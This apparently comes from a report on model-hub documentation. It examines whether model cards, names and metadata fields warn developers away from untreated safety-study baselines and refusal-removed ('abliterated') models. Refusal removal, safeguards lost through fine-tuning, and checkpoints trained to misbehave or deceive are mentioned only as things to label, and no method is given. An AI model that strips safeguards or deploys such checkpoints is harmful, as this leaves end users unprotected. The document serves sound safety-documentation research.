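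In a more recent study, *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how they pick language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one estimated that 90% of choices are made this way. Five had little or no awareness of leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. Those who knew the rankings distrusted them but still used them to narrow their options. The interviews covered commercial services such as ChatGPT as well as open models, so they are only indirect evidence about how people choose models on hubs.

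Someone who recommends a model can pass on some of the information in its card if they have read it. But they may have got the model's name from someone else without reading the card, and a leaderboard position doesn't show whether a model was the control condition in an experiment.

Researchers sometimes publish their criteria for choosing models. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, chose three open models by their scores on a test of fixing software faults, their download counts and the variety of their designs. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) required models that could run offline, follow instructions, accept long inputs and fit on the team's own server. Neither paper lists safety documentation as a criterion, though these are only two examples and neither team was building a product for the public. The second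 team used only instruct models because they follow detailed prompts better, although whether a model is an instruct model is probably the most important distinction for refusals.

Companies may be less exposed to mix-ups on hubs than these examples suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined AI agents that organizations had deployed and found that 17 of 20 used proprietary models. A company that buys access to a proprietary model from its developer can't accidentally get a safety study's baseline instead. Teams chose models by testing them, and used open ones because of cost or regulation.

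### Routes that skip the card

People can load a model by name or copy an Ollama command, as described earlier, without using the card. Even someone who opens the model's page can get the loading code without reading the card. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* points visitors to a button that shows this code. According to Hugging Face's nielsr in *Add library_name and code highlighting*, a "Use this model" button appears at the top right of the page, so visitors can probably copy the code before scrolling through any of the card.

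Hugging Face generates the code behind this button from its own templates, so a researcher can't simply add a warning such as "untreated baseline, do not deploy" above the first line. When nielsr enabled the button for one model in *Add library name*, the model's author replied that the code didn't work and asked how to change it.

Programming tools make it even quicker to start using a model. JetBrains' *PyCharm 2025.1 Help* describes a code editor that lists Hugging Face models and inserts the code for one when the programmer clicks "Use Model". The card appears if the programmer hovers over the model's name or asks for it. This makes the card easier to reach than in a browser, but the programmer can still skip it.

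Software can also choose models. *SEMAG* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents cooperate to write code. Following one prompt, an agent names the model best suited to a task, based on a discussion, and gives a reason. Following a second prompt, another agent matches that name to a list of available models and takes the newest version. Neither prompt includes a step for reading a model's documentation. If the first agent answered "harbor-8b" and the list contained the invented models "harbor-8b-baseline" and "harbor-8b-protected", the second agent would have to choose between them by name alone. SEMAG's prompt mentions names ending in "-latest", which are typical of commercial services, so the system may never have chosen from a hub, but the same prompts would work on a list of hub models.

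Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now has a section for agents, which covers a command-line tool and a server they can connect to. Agents could read model cards more thoroughly than people do, since an agent can read fifty cards in full without getting bored. But that depends on the agent's instructions, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents open a card before choosing a model.

### What people go to the card for

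Some people do consult model cards. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), a study of AI agents that reorganize code, uses sampling settings taken from its Qwen model's card, including a repetition penalty of 1.05. But even a careful reader who visits a card to look up a setting can miss the section on limitations.

Users on Hugging Face's discussion pages show a similar interest in getting models to run. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labeled the topics of 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models. Half the threads concerned language models, and half concerned models that also handle images, audio or video.

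| Topic | Threads |
|---|---|
| Access and licensing | 137 |
| Running and deploying the model | 121 |
| Documentation and example code | 72 |
| Quality of the output | 53 |
| Bias and moderation | 4 |

Two threads were about bias and two were about content moderation, which users typically complained was too strict. By contrast, 29 threads discussed example code. One user ran the code from a README exactly as written and reported an error and a misspelled command.

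These counts don't show that people ignore safety passages. Someone who reads a warning, understands it and picks another model has no reason to start a thread. Liu and colleagues also considered only models with at least 50 threads, a threshold few safety artifacts would have met. They left out models whose discussions were mostly political or otherwise non-technical, which may have removed some arguments about bias.

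### Why popularity is not evidence of reading

Popular models tend to have better cards, but this doesn't show that users read them. The largest comparison is *Learning From the Best*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026). They collected data on 2.67 million Hugging Face models in February 2026 and kept 66,909, dropping those that were less than about six months old, were smaller than 300 megabytes or had fewer than two likes. They compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes.

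The popular models' cards were about twice as long as the others', with a median of 451 words against 234 when ranked by downloads. They also had more code examples and more links to papers. Card length was the most useful of 26 features in a program the researchers trained to predict which models were popular. The researchers also reviewed 18 popular cards by hand, and a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

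The figure of 12 in 18 is encouraging, but it is little evidence that people read the section, since a card can include one that everyone skips. The sample is also small, so the true share among popular models could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%. The researchers didn't run the same search on unpopular cards, so it isn't known whether popular ones include the section more often.

The link between long cards and popularity has other explanations too. A large company has both a famous name and staff to write documentation, so its models would have long cards and many downloads even if nobody read the cards. Wu and colleagues make no causal claim, and they note that downloads include automated calls from scripts and applications. A server that downloads a model every night adds to the count without anyone visiting the page. Their results are consistent with automated downloading, since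 the metadata fields that help software find and load a model were somewhat more common among heavily downloaded models but were almost unrelated to likes, which require a person to click.

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a language model called SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

The closest thing to an experiment is also from 2022. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

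The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the holiday would have affected the comparison models too. With groups this small, a few models that happened to become popular could explain the second batch's rise. The study is therefore weak evidence that better cards attract downloads.

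Downloads are also the wrong measure for a safety warning. A successful warning on an unprotected baseline leads some visitors to leave without the model, so downloads should fall. Good code examples on the same card could raise downloads and offset that drop. To find out whether people respond to the warning, researchers would need to vary it independently of the rest of the card and record which model each visitor took.

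### Noticing the warning and understanding it

The most optimistic result on what readers notice comes from a user study that was part of Hugging Face's work on its *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022). Participants ranked the sections of a model card by which they would look at first, and Hugging Face reports that "Bias, Risks and Limitations" came second. But participants were predicting their own behavior in a survey by the company that promotes the cards, and they may have been reluctant to say that they skip the section on risks.

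Self-report also limits newer work. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) puts the same 16 core questions to people who publish models on Hugging Face and developers who reuse them, on subjects including trust and the use of documentation. The answers can show where the two groups disagree, but not which paragraphs anyone reads.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) watched people use a model card. They first showed ten experts in machine learning, language technology or AI ethics an ordinary card and a redesigned one. All ten said the amount of text in the ordinary card made it hard to skim. Eight said the new layout helped them focus on information, and one of them mentioned having missed details before. So even an expert who had agreed to study a card for an hour could overlook parts of it.

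Length makes this worse. Laufer and colleagues found a median card length of 238 words, which takes about a minute to read. The 18 popular cards that Wu and colleagues reviewed averaged 1,129 words, or nearly five minutes. One participant in Crisan and colleagues' study said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if a card took a lot of effort, which is enough time to read the first 120 to 160 words at an ordinary speed. One person's remark doesn't establish how long people spend on cards, but it suggests that a warning in the first sentence is much more likely to be read than one near the end.

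The strongest evidence on how well people understand model cards comes from the second half of the same study. Crisan and colleagues recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst explored the Hugging Face card for a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative, and described what they were looking for.

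Almost half of the participants couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier, two thought its parent model also judged sentiment, one mistook the training dataset for the model, and one couldn't answer. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident in their answer. Part of the difficulty was that the information was split between two cards, one for the parent model and one for the fine-tuned version. Users of derivative models on today's hubs often face the same problem.

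The safety passages were no easier to understand. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how to tell which uses were unintended. Another took "bias" to mean that a model fits its training data too closely, rather than discrimination. People who can't tell from a model's card that it sorts sentences into positive and negative probably won't work out that "unfiltered-cb-lat" has two safeguards, or that harmless fine-tuning can remove both.

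Better design seems to help. Eighteen of the 20 participants found the redesigned card easier to read and understand. It stated the model's purpose in bullet points, used less jargon and hid technical details until the reader asked for them. However, the researchers had designed the card themselves, and they demonstrated it after participants had spent time on the ordinary card for the same model, so some of the improvement may have come from practice and the demonstration.

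### Believing the warning and acting on it

Nobody seems to have measured whether people believe the warnings in model cards, but interviews show that people distrust what developers write about their own models. The researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed trusted their peers most, then independent testers, and the companies least. Nine of the 12 people Jiang and colleagues interviewed had found that models did not perform as their makers claimed.

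This distrust may not extend to warnings. A company gains by exaggerating its model's abilities, but a research group gains little by describing its own baseline as unsafe, so a skeptical reader has good reason to believe the warning. The bigger danger is probably that readers mistake a specific warning for a routine one. An ethicist in Crisan and colleagues' study called statements about bias a "cop-out" because they indicate only that there is some bias somewhere. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 89.2% of the limitations sections among the 100 most popular cards. When ordinary models' cards include that disclaimer, a reader has little reason to think it means something more serious on the card of a model trained to misbehave.

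There is even less evidence on whether people act on warnings. People can believe a warning and still not know what to do, especially if the card doesn't name an alternative. For example, "Use responsibly" gives readers less to act on than "This is the untreated baseline; for the protected version, use harbor-8b-protected."

When people read the card also matters. The researchers Sadeghi and colleagues studied tended to reuse a model across projects once they found one that was good enough. Someone who reads the warning after a week of fine-tuning has to throw away that week's work to act on it. The same is true of a developer who reads the card only when something breaks, as one expert in Crisan and colleagues' study said some people do.

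### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people download an untreated baseline whose card has an accurate and fairly clear warning. Each percentage in the table is the share of people who complete a step, out of those who completed the previous one.

| Step | Invented probability | People remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the card | 40% | 400 |
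| Notice the warning | 50% | 200 |
| Understand it | 60% | 120 |
| Believe it | 80% | 96 |
| Act on it | 50% | 48 |

None of the steps looks hopeless, and the warning does well on belief. Yet it changes the behavior of only 48 people, or 4.8%, because the losses multiply:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.048

If the researchers rewrite the warning so well that 90% of the people who notice it understand it, the total rises to 72. If they instead keep the wording and move the warning to a place that 80% of downloaders both reach and notice, the total rises to 192. With these numbers, moving the warning helps far more than rewriting it, though it might not if, for example, nearly everyone already saw the warning but few could understand it.

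The calculation includes all 1,000 people, though many of them may not need the warning. If 900 are researchers who came from the paper and want the baseline, the warning matters only for the other 100, and at 4.8% it changes the behavior of about five of them. The real figure could be even lower, because people who don't know the paper are probably less likely to open the card and understand its vocabulary.

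However, people often choose models in groups. Thirteen of the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study said a card's usefulness depended on whether they could share it with colleagues. If each of five team members independently has a 4.8% chance of acting on the warning, and one is enough to stop the team, the team has about a 22% chance of stopping. The chance is lower if all five copied the same command from the same tutorial, because they would probably all miss the warning together.

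### Are developers expert readers?

One objection is that the example treats developers like consumers faced with a privacy notice. Most consumers have no legal training, gain little from reading the notice and can't negotiate its terms. A developer picking a model has technical knowledge, a professional interest in choosing well, and many other models to choose from. If developers read documentation carefully, the invented probabilities are far too low.

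The objection holds for some kinds of information. The team that copied its settings from Qwen's card, the users who found faults in example code and the engineers who wanted training logs were using documentation as experts do. Crisan and colleagues' sample of 20 analysts also represents specialists poorly, because the researchers excluded people with degrees in the field.

But technical skill doesn't seem to help readers understand every part of a model card. Half of those 20 analysts wrote code at least weekly and the other half rarely or never did, but Crisan and colleagues saw no large differences between the two groups' responses. In Sadeghi and colleagues' interviews, both of the systems and privacy researchers were unfamiliar with leaderboards, and one didn't know what the columns of test scores meant.

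Many people who download models aren't experts. A hobbyist who runs a compressed model at home with one command gets the same model page and warning as a professional but has less reason to read them.

Experts also test models instead of reading about them. In both the 2023 and the 2026 interviews, people trusted their own trials more than what others had written. Testing is sensible and would catch a model that can't do the job, but it would catch missing refusals only if the trial included harmful requests. A developer who tests a homework helper on algebra and essay questions may get good answers from both the baseline and the protected model, and so have no reason to look at the card again.

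## Names as safety labels

A safety label in a model's name would reach more people than the same label in the model card, because developers who never open the card still have to type, paste or click the name. The name also appears in search results, code and settings files. But names are short and already hold a lot of other information, and nobody checks them.

### What names contain now

Jiang and colleagues sorted the parts of 200 Hugging Face model names into twelve kinds, none of which is safety status. The kinds are architecture (the network's design), size, number of layers, number of parameters, version, language, task, dataset, traits of the dataset, training process, method of adaptation, and "other". They found no new kinds in the names of another 50 models.

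The researchers then asked 108 Hugging Face users which parts of a model's name they considered important, and had GPT-4 label the parts of 14,296 names of models with more than 50 downloads. Architecture was the most popular choice, at 64%, and about 85% of the names included it. The task was important to 53% of users but appeared in only 32% of names, the version was important to 48% but appeared in 11%, and the number of parameters was important to 43% but appeared in 12%.

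These results don't show that users are indifferent to safety status, because respondents chose from the list of twelve, which did not include it. The names also date from August 2023, before "abliterated" was a common word on the hub.

The survey asked which changes call for a new model name rather than another hyphenated part on the old one. Only 43 of the 108 respondents chose a modified training method, and only 31 chose a changed dataset. Most safety treatments are changes of these two kinds, so many developers would give a treated model and its baseline names that differ only near the end. This helps explain why protected and unprotected models have such similar names.

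### What an automatic check can detect

Jiang and colleagues also built DARA, a program that checks a model's declared type against its weights file. It loads the weights, feeds the network dummy input, and records its layers and how they connect. A classifier then predicts the model's type, architecture and task from this record. DARA flags the model if a prediction differs from the label in the configuration file or the tags. In tests on 4,108 models, the best versions got the type right 99% of the time, the detailed architecture 72% and the task 76%.

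DARA can't detect a missing safeguard because it examines a model's layers but not their weights, and refusal training changes only the weights. An untreated baseline and a protected model with the same architecture would produce the same record, and the eighteen Deep Ignorance models all share one architecture. The researchers encountered this limit with harmless speech models, when DARA confused several that have nearly identical layers and differ mainly in their training or data.

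Errors about architecture are also easier to notice without a tool than missing safeguards, which don't affect loading. When Nvidia listed the wrong architecture for its Parakeet speech model, users had trouble loading it and looked for the cause.

### Decoding "Safety Oracle"

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built safety into a model's first stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. They scored training text for harmfulness, rewrote some of the harmful text and trained the model on refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) later tested six of the resulting models and gave each a short label. They call the model that combines all the protections "Safety Oracle", but its name on Hugging Face is 85 characters long, excluding the account name, "locuslab".

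The account belongs to Locus Lab, a university group. The table lists the parts of the name in order. Some meanings are guesses based on the two papers and the names of related models.

| Part of the name | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| mix_ift | Instruction fine-tuning on a mixture of data |
| v9 | Ninth version, probably of the fine-tuning recipe |
| smollm2-1.7b | The SmolLM2 architecture, with 1.7 billion weights |
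| score0 | Unaltered text only if its harmfulness score is 0 |
| rephrase123 | Harmful text, probably with scores 1 to 3, rewritten as educational or cautionary text |
| mild_ref45 | Mild refusals, probably for text with scores 4 and 5 |
| metadata_5p | Tags that mark harmful text, perhaps on 5% of something |
| 600B | 600 billion tokens of training |
| metamix3p-1k-0 | Unclear |

The figure of 600 billion training tokens is fairly certain, since *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a follow-up study, trains models of the same size and architecture on that amount. An outsider wouldn't understand much of the rest of the name. It doesn't include the word "safe", and "score0" could be mistaken for a very bad test result. The evaluators' label, "safety oracle", is easier to remember but not much clearer, because it sounds like a guard model that judges other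 models' answers.

The other five models have similar names. Each begins with "mix_ift_v4-smollm2-1.7b-" and ends with "-600B".

| Evaluators' label | Middle of the repository name |
|---|---|
| Raw Data | all_raw_folders_baseline |
| Score 0 | score0_only |
| Score 0 + Rephrase data | score0_mix_rephrased_from_beginning |
| Score 0 + Rephrase data + Metatags | score0_mix_rephrased_from_beginning_metadata |
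| Score 0 + Rephrase data + Refusals | base-score0_mix_rephrase123_with_mild_refusal45 |

The untreated model's name includes "baseline", but only after 40 other characters. The name of the model with refusals includes "base", although "ift" suggests it is an instruct model. The safety tags appear as "metadata", which usually means something else on a hub. A near twin of Safety Oracle has "metadata45_10p" in its name where Safety Oracle has "metadata_5p".

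These names probably work well for the lab, though they weren't written for people outside it. The lab has 180 models on its account and needs to know exactly how it made each one. A name that records how a model was made is hard to separate from the weights.

Locus Lab has published "safelm-1.7b" and "safelm-1.7b-instruct" for outside users. The listing in its *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* shows 302 downloads for the instruct model and 7 for Safety Oracle. The short name may be one reason for the difference, though the lab also seems to present SafeLM as its main release.

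The short name leaves out the recipe. The sample code in Locus Lab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* loads a model whose longer name ends in "instruct_rephrase_refusal_moral_ed_600B". In that name, "moral_ed" probably stands for moral education, and there is no mention of the tags. SafeLM may therefore be a different model from Safety Oracle, but the card doesn't contain enough information to tell. Another account's upload, *safeLM Pretrain LF*, repeats the card's description of "our natively safe base model". Someone would have to compare the weights to find out whether that description still applies.

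### The case for a required role word

A conference, a funder or a laboratory could require researchers to put a role word in the name of every unprotected model, such as "baseline-unprotected" or "unsafe-research". The argument for this assumes that people see the name and understand the word, that the word stays in the names of copies, and that honest authors use it.

The premise that people see a model's name is strong for the person who picks the model on a hub, but weaker for people who use it later. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, describes code that calls a model through an alias, a short name that the provider can point at a newer model. The weights and safety filters can then change while the code stays the same. If an alias pointed at an untreated baseline, a colleague reading the code would not see the role word. The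 same happens when someone renames a local copy.

Understanding these words is a bigger problem, because researchers themselves use them inconsistently. The card of dlab-spp's *filtered-1.7b-base* describes the model as a "filtered baseline", even though its developers applied a safety measure by keeping it from learning from documents labeled unsafe. Agnihotri and colleagues studied a series of models with different ingredients left out, which are ablations in the usual sense, but they use "ablated" for the copies whose refusals they removed.

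"Baseline-unprotected" is clearer than "baseline", but it might be false. The "ift" in the Raw Data model's name suggests instruction tuning, which often teaches a model to refuse some requests. "Baseline-untreated" means only that the lab left out the treatment. A newcomer may not know which treatment that is, but that is better than being misled. "Unsafe-research" is worse than either, since it could describe a model that lacks refusals, a model trained to deceive its users, or research on unsafe models.

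Names that sound reassuring are even riskier. Featherless sells access to two models called "safety_model", from accounts whose names suggest student projects on a university course. Featherless' *cs-552-2026-group1/safety_model* (2026) calls the first a "foundational layer for mitigating risks", but adds that more information is needed about its capabilities and training. Featherless' *cs-552-2026-the-transformers/safety_model* (2026) treats the use of TRL, a general training library, as a sign that the second is optimized for safety, and recommends it for systems that need "robust content moderation". Both descriptions were probably based mainly on the model's name.

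Accounts that compress models usually keep the original name, including any role word, and add a suffix, as two of them did with huihui-ai's "abliterated" model. People who merge or fine-tune models tend to choose new names. When a derivative keeps a role word, the word may no longer be accurate. If someone trains an untreated baseline to refuse harmful requests, "untreated" understates its safety, and a user may pass over a decent model. If someone fine-tunes a model called "protected" and the safeguard breaks, the name becomes dangerous because it implies protection the model no longer has. This is a good reason to require labels for missing protection and to be wary of labels that indicate protection is present.

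The last premise is that honest authors will cooperate. Safety researchers have little reason to hide what their baselines are, and several already mark them voluntarily. Locus Lab uses "baseline" and EleutherAI uses "unfiltered". Naming habits elsewhere on the hub are less encouraging. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found that only 17% had a keyword for how their makers had modified them, such as "finetuned" or "8bit". In a sample of 384 names, they counted 148 different ways of arranging the parts, none of which Hugging Face enforces.

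The rule is meant for honest uploaders, so it matters less that dishonest ones will ignore it. A more serious objection is that people may start to assume a model is protected if its name has no role word. Ordinary base models wouldn't have one, and neither would the coding models that did worse than the official ones in Han and Takahashi's audit. A rule limited to safety research could make all of these models look safer than they are, so whoever introduces it should state that a missing role word doesn't indicate whether a model is safe.

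Renaming old models is probably not worth the trouble, because papers such as the abliteration study list exact repository names and programs load models by those names. A naming rule for new uploads, with a note at the top of old model cards, would avoid broken links.

### Helping the wrong people

If every laboratory put "unsafe-research" in the names of its unsafe models, the label would help people avoid those models, but it would also let anyone list them with a single search.

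This has already happened with uncensoring keywords. 10a Labs reports that Triangle104, one of the busiest copiers of refusal-removed models, selected models whose names or metadata contained them. The company found its own sample largely by keyword, so any copier in it could appear to select models that way. But Triangle104 was clearly choosing refusal-removed models, which made up 74% of everything it published, compared with 6% for RichardErkhov, who seems to convert almost anything.

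An account like this could copy a research checkpoint because of the role word in its name. The researchers could then no longer withdraw the model or correct its documentation everywhere. The extra downloads could also get the model into Featherless' catalogue, where it would reach people who had never searched for anything unsafe.

How much harm this does depends on what the searchers would otherwise have used. They already have thousands of refusal-removed models, many built from capable chat models that follow instructions well. The Raw Data baseline has only 1.7 billion weights, and the Deep Ignorance baseline can't hold a conversation. Someone who wants help with fraud gains almost nothing from either. A model trained to misbehave may be even less useful to them, since it might also give them false answers.

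Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year would download a baseline by mistake, and a role word in its name stops 10 of them. The same word attracts 50 people who want an unsafe model, but 49 of them would otherwise have found another that suited them just as well. The word then prevents 10 mistakes and gives one person a new ability to do harm, so it is worth having unless that person does more than 10 times as much harm as an average mistake.

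For some checkpoints, a role word in the name could easily do more harm than good. If a model has been trained on rare and dangerous material, a searcher may have no substitute for it, and one deliberate misuse could be far worse than ten bad answers from a homework helper. A role word would help that searcher find the model. But leaving it out would hide the danger from ordinary users, while a determined searcher could still read the paper. The better question for those few models is whether anyone should be able to download them without restriction.

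For ordinary untreated baselines, the benefit of a label in the name to people who want to avoid them probably outweighs the help it gives people who want them. Using "untreated" rather than "unsafe" or "uncensored" can improve the balance further, because it is less likely to match the searches people make now, though they could learn to search for it if it became standard.

### Four ways to name the same models

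A role prefix is one way to separate a study's models. The table applies four naming conventions to Safety Oracle, to the model with only filtering and rewriting, and to the Raw Data baseline. The new names and the account "locuslab-controls" are invented.

| Convention | Safety Oracle | Filtering and rewriting only | Raw Data baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prefix | locuslab/treated-full-smollm2-1.7b | locuslab/ablation-filter-rewrite-smollm2-1.7b | locuslab/baseline-untreated-smollm2-1.7b |
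| Separate account | locuslab/smollm2-1.7b-full | locuslab-controls/smollm2-1.7b-filter-rewrite | locuslab-controls/smollm2-1.7b-raw |
| Version number | locuslab/smollm2-1.7b-v3.0.0 | locuslab/smollm2-1.7b-v2.0.0 | locuslab/smollm2-1.7b-v1.0.0 |
| Neutral code | locuslab/sp-7f3a | locuslab/sp-2c91 | locuslab/sp-b058 |

The role prefix puts the most important difference first, and a compressed copy called "baseline-untreated-smollm2-1.7b-GGUF" would still have the prefix. The name "ablation-no-refusals" would be accurate for the middle model, since its training left out the refusal data, but many people would think it meant a model that never refuses. It is safer for the name to list what the model has.

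A separate account keeps the controls away from the finished models and lets the lab explain them all on one profile page. The account name is also part of each model's address, so it appears in code. But if someone else uploaded a copy of "smollm2-1.7b-raw" to another account, the original account name would be lost, and the new address would not show that the model came from a set of controls.

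Version numbers are meant to track successive releases rather than safety. In semantic versioning, which is used for ordinary software, the first number goes up for changes that break compatibility, the second for new features and the third for repairs. People expect a higher number to mean a newer and usually better release. But the Raw Data baseline isn't an old release that the lab has improved on, and "v2.0.0" doesn't show that the middle model is an ablation. The existing "v9" and "v4" probably count fine-tuning recipes rather than levels of protection.

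Model developers don't use version numbers consistently. Ajibode and colleagues found explicit versions in 6.64% of model names. They found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major and minor releases, and 40.87% of changes to weight files weren't reflected in the name's version or in the documentation. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that all nine commercial providers it examined offered versioned model names, but none tied its content policy to a version. A version number can identify exactly which checkpoint someone tested, but it doesn't describe the model's role.

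A neutral code contains no description to search for or misread, so users depend entirely on the record that goes with it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training large DeepSeek models, describes such a system. The name users call is only an entry point, and the model's identity is in a manifest, a structured file stored beside the weights. Each stage of training adds its settings and parent model to the record as soon as it finishes, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

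A coded name works inside one organization, where the same team controls the weights, the manifest and the software that reads it. On a public hub, someone who copies "sp-b058" without its metadata creates a copy that nobody can identify, and a person choosing from a list has no reason to avoid it. A code also wouldn't hide the model from an account like Triangle104, which selected by metadata as well as names, and people who read only the name would be the most likely to miss the warning.

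Researchers can use both a prefix and a metadata record. The prefix needs no new software, so they can add one to their next upload even if the hub never provides a field for the same information.

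## Safety metadata that software can read

A metadata record can hold facts that don't fit in a model's name, and a program can check the record before loading the model. To prevent mix-ups, the record needs a field for the model's role in an experiment, with a fixed list of values that every program interprets the same way, but none of the four main metadata formats has such a field.

### What the existing formats can record

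| Format | Closest fields | How to mark a baseline or an intentionally unsafe checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face card header | Tags, parent model | Invent a tag |
| SPDX AI profile | Safety risk level | Write it in free text |
| CycloneDX model card | Limitations, tags, ancestors | Write it in free text or invent a tag |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Limitations, intended use | Write it in free text, if the law requires the form at all |

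Because Hugging Face lets uploaders invent tags, one laboratory could write "untreated-baseline", another "control" and a third "no-intervention", and a program would have to check for all three. The parent field can't link a baseline to a filtered model that the laboratory trained separately from scratch, because its four relations only cover models made from other models. Hugging Face also has a field for linking a model to its newer version. A laboratory could use it to send visitors from the baseline to the protected model, but a program that always followed the link would replace a researcher's control with the protected model.

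SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is a standard for describing what a piece of software contains. Its AI profile, a group of fields for AI systems, includes a safety risk level. SPDX's *SafetyRiskAssessmentType* lists the four permitted values: serious, high, medium and low. They come from an EU method for assessing general product safety, and SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* warns that they differ from the categories in the EU's AI Act. A risk level depends on where someone uses the model, so an untreated baseline might be low-risk on a researcher's own computer and serious in a counseling app. A program that reads "high" in this field can't determine whether the model is a control, a model trained to deceive, or a well-protected model in a dangerous job.

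The field is also optional, according to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. SPDX's *AI*, which gives the profile's conformance rules, requires only two statements, both about the license. An uploader could therefore publish a valid record for an intentionally unsafe checkpoint without mentioning that it is unsafe.

SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January, and its *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release by mid-October. Version 3.1 adds a "Safety" profile, which Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, describes as a way to document "safety artifacts". Here the term means the evidence that makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices keep to show that they meet industry safety standards. Someone looking for a place to label a safety study's models could easily pick this profile by mistake.

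CycloneDX is another format for the software bills of materials described earlier. Its *AI Models and Model Cards* describes fields for technical limitations, ethical considerations and tags, and a section for a model's ancestors. Ecma TC54's *Overview* of the standard lists safety among the things a bill of materials should make visible. The documentation of SBoM, a programming library for the format, recommends including a model card for every machine-learning model. But a research checkpoint's role would have to go in a tag or free text, which creates the same problem as on Hugging Face.

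The EU's Model Documentation Form is part of a code of practice for companies that have to comply with the AI Act. Chae and colleagues list its subjects as training data, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended use and restrictions. A developer could describe a baseline under the last of these. Most safety researchers won't have to, because the duty to inform other developers generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source license. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so each Deep Ignorance model took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or 2.3 × 10²², which is less than 1/400 of the threshold.

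### Whether uploaders would fill in a new field

A consortium led by NIST has written a "zero draft", an early text for a future standard on documenting datasets and models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared it with Hugging Face model cards from December 2025. A card passed their first test if about a quarter of the text in at least one of its headings matched a heading in the draft. Among 39 of the most popular models, 54% of cards passed against the draft's template for models. Among 92 documented models with fewer than 100,000 downloads, 35% did. With a second measure of similarity, the figures were 44% and 29%.

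Bajcsy and Keyrouz call this the lowest bar for compliance, and a heading can pass with nothing under it. Their vocabulary comparison has the same weakness. The two most frequent words in the 1.58 million cards they processed were "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's unfilled template repeats the phrase "More Information Needed".

Part of the vocabulary comparison also seems to be wrong. Bajcsy and Keyrouz say that 28 words from the draft, including "behavior" and "capabilities", appear in no Hugging Face card. Both of those words are in the card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the Deep Ignorance baseline. They probably made an error in processing the text, so the comparison of headings is more reliable.

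They mention in passing that about 1.5 million models had no task tag, although the tag is one of the most basic and Hugging Face adds it automatically for some kinds of model. An optional field for research roles would probably stay empty on most pages. It could still be useful, because only safety researchers would need to fill it in, but a program could not assume that a model with an empty field is ordinary.

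### A safety card for open models

The safety card that Chae and colleagues proposed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is a more detailed record with three main subjects. The first is parentage, which includes the exact parent checkpoint, any merging, and other models that supplied training examples or feedback. The second is the origin of the alignment training, with a yes-or-no box for each stage and a note of whether people or an AI model provided the feedback. The third is observed behavior, for which developers record how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play and gradual escalation, how large the test was, and who judged it.

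The card would improve on most current documentation, but it wasn't designed for research controls. Its model types are base, instruction-tuned, chat and agentic. The Deep Ignorance baseline and the strongly filtered model are both base models, and neither had any of the listed stages of alignment training. The only box for content filtering is in the synthetic data section. The two models could therefore have nearly identical cards unless the card added a role field or EleutherAI explained the difference in free text.

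Chae and colleagues make scores on standard tests optional because they consider a model's origins more informative. That is reasonable for a general model card, but a claim that a model is hardened should require scores.

Chae and colleagues reply to several objections, including that compulsory disclosure often burdens companies without informing anyone, as with privacy notices. They answer that developers are more capable readers than consumers, but the evidence on how people read model cards only partly supports this. They also argue that weak voluntary documentation may lead to stricter regulation. They agree that a template shouldn't have too many items, but theirs has dozens of boxes, and EleutherAI would have had to fill in eighteen copies.

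Another objection is that developers will choose what to disclose. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure is harder when the card, the usage policy and the license all have to agree. This is a weak answer, since the same developer usually writes or picks all three. Their second suggestion, outside audits and checks by the hub, is more convincing because auditors and the hub have different incentives from the developer.

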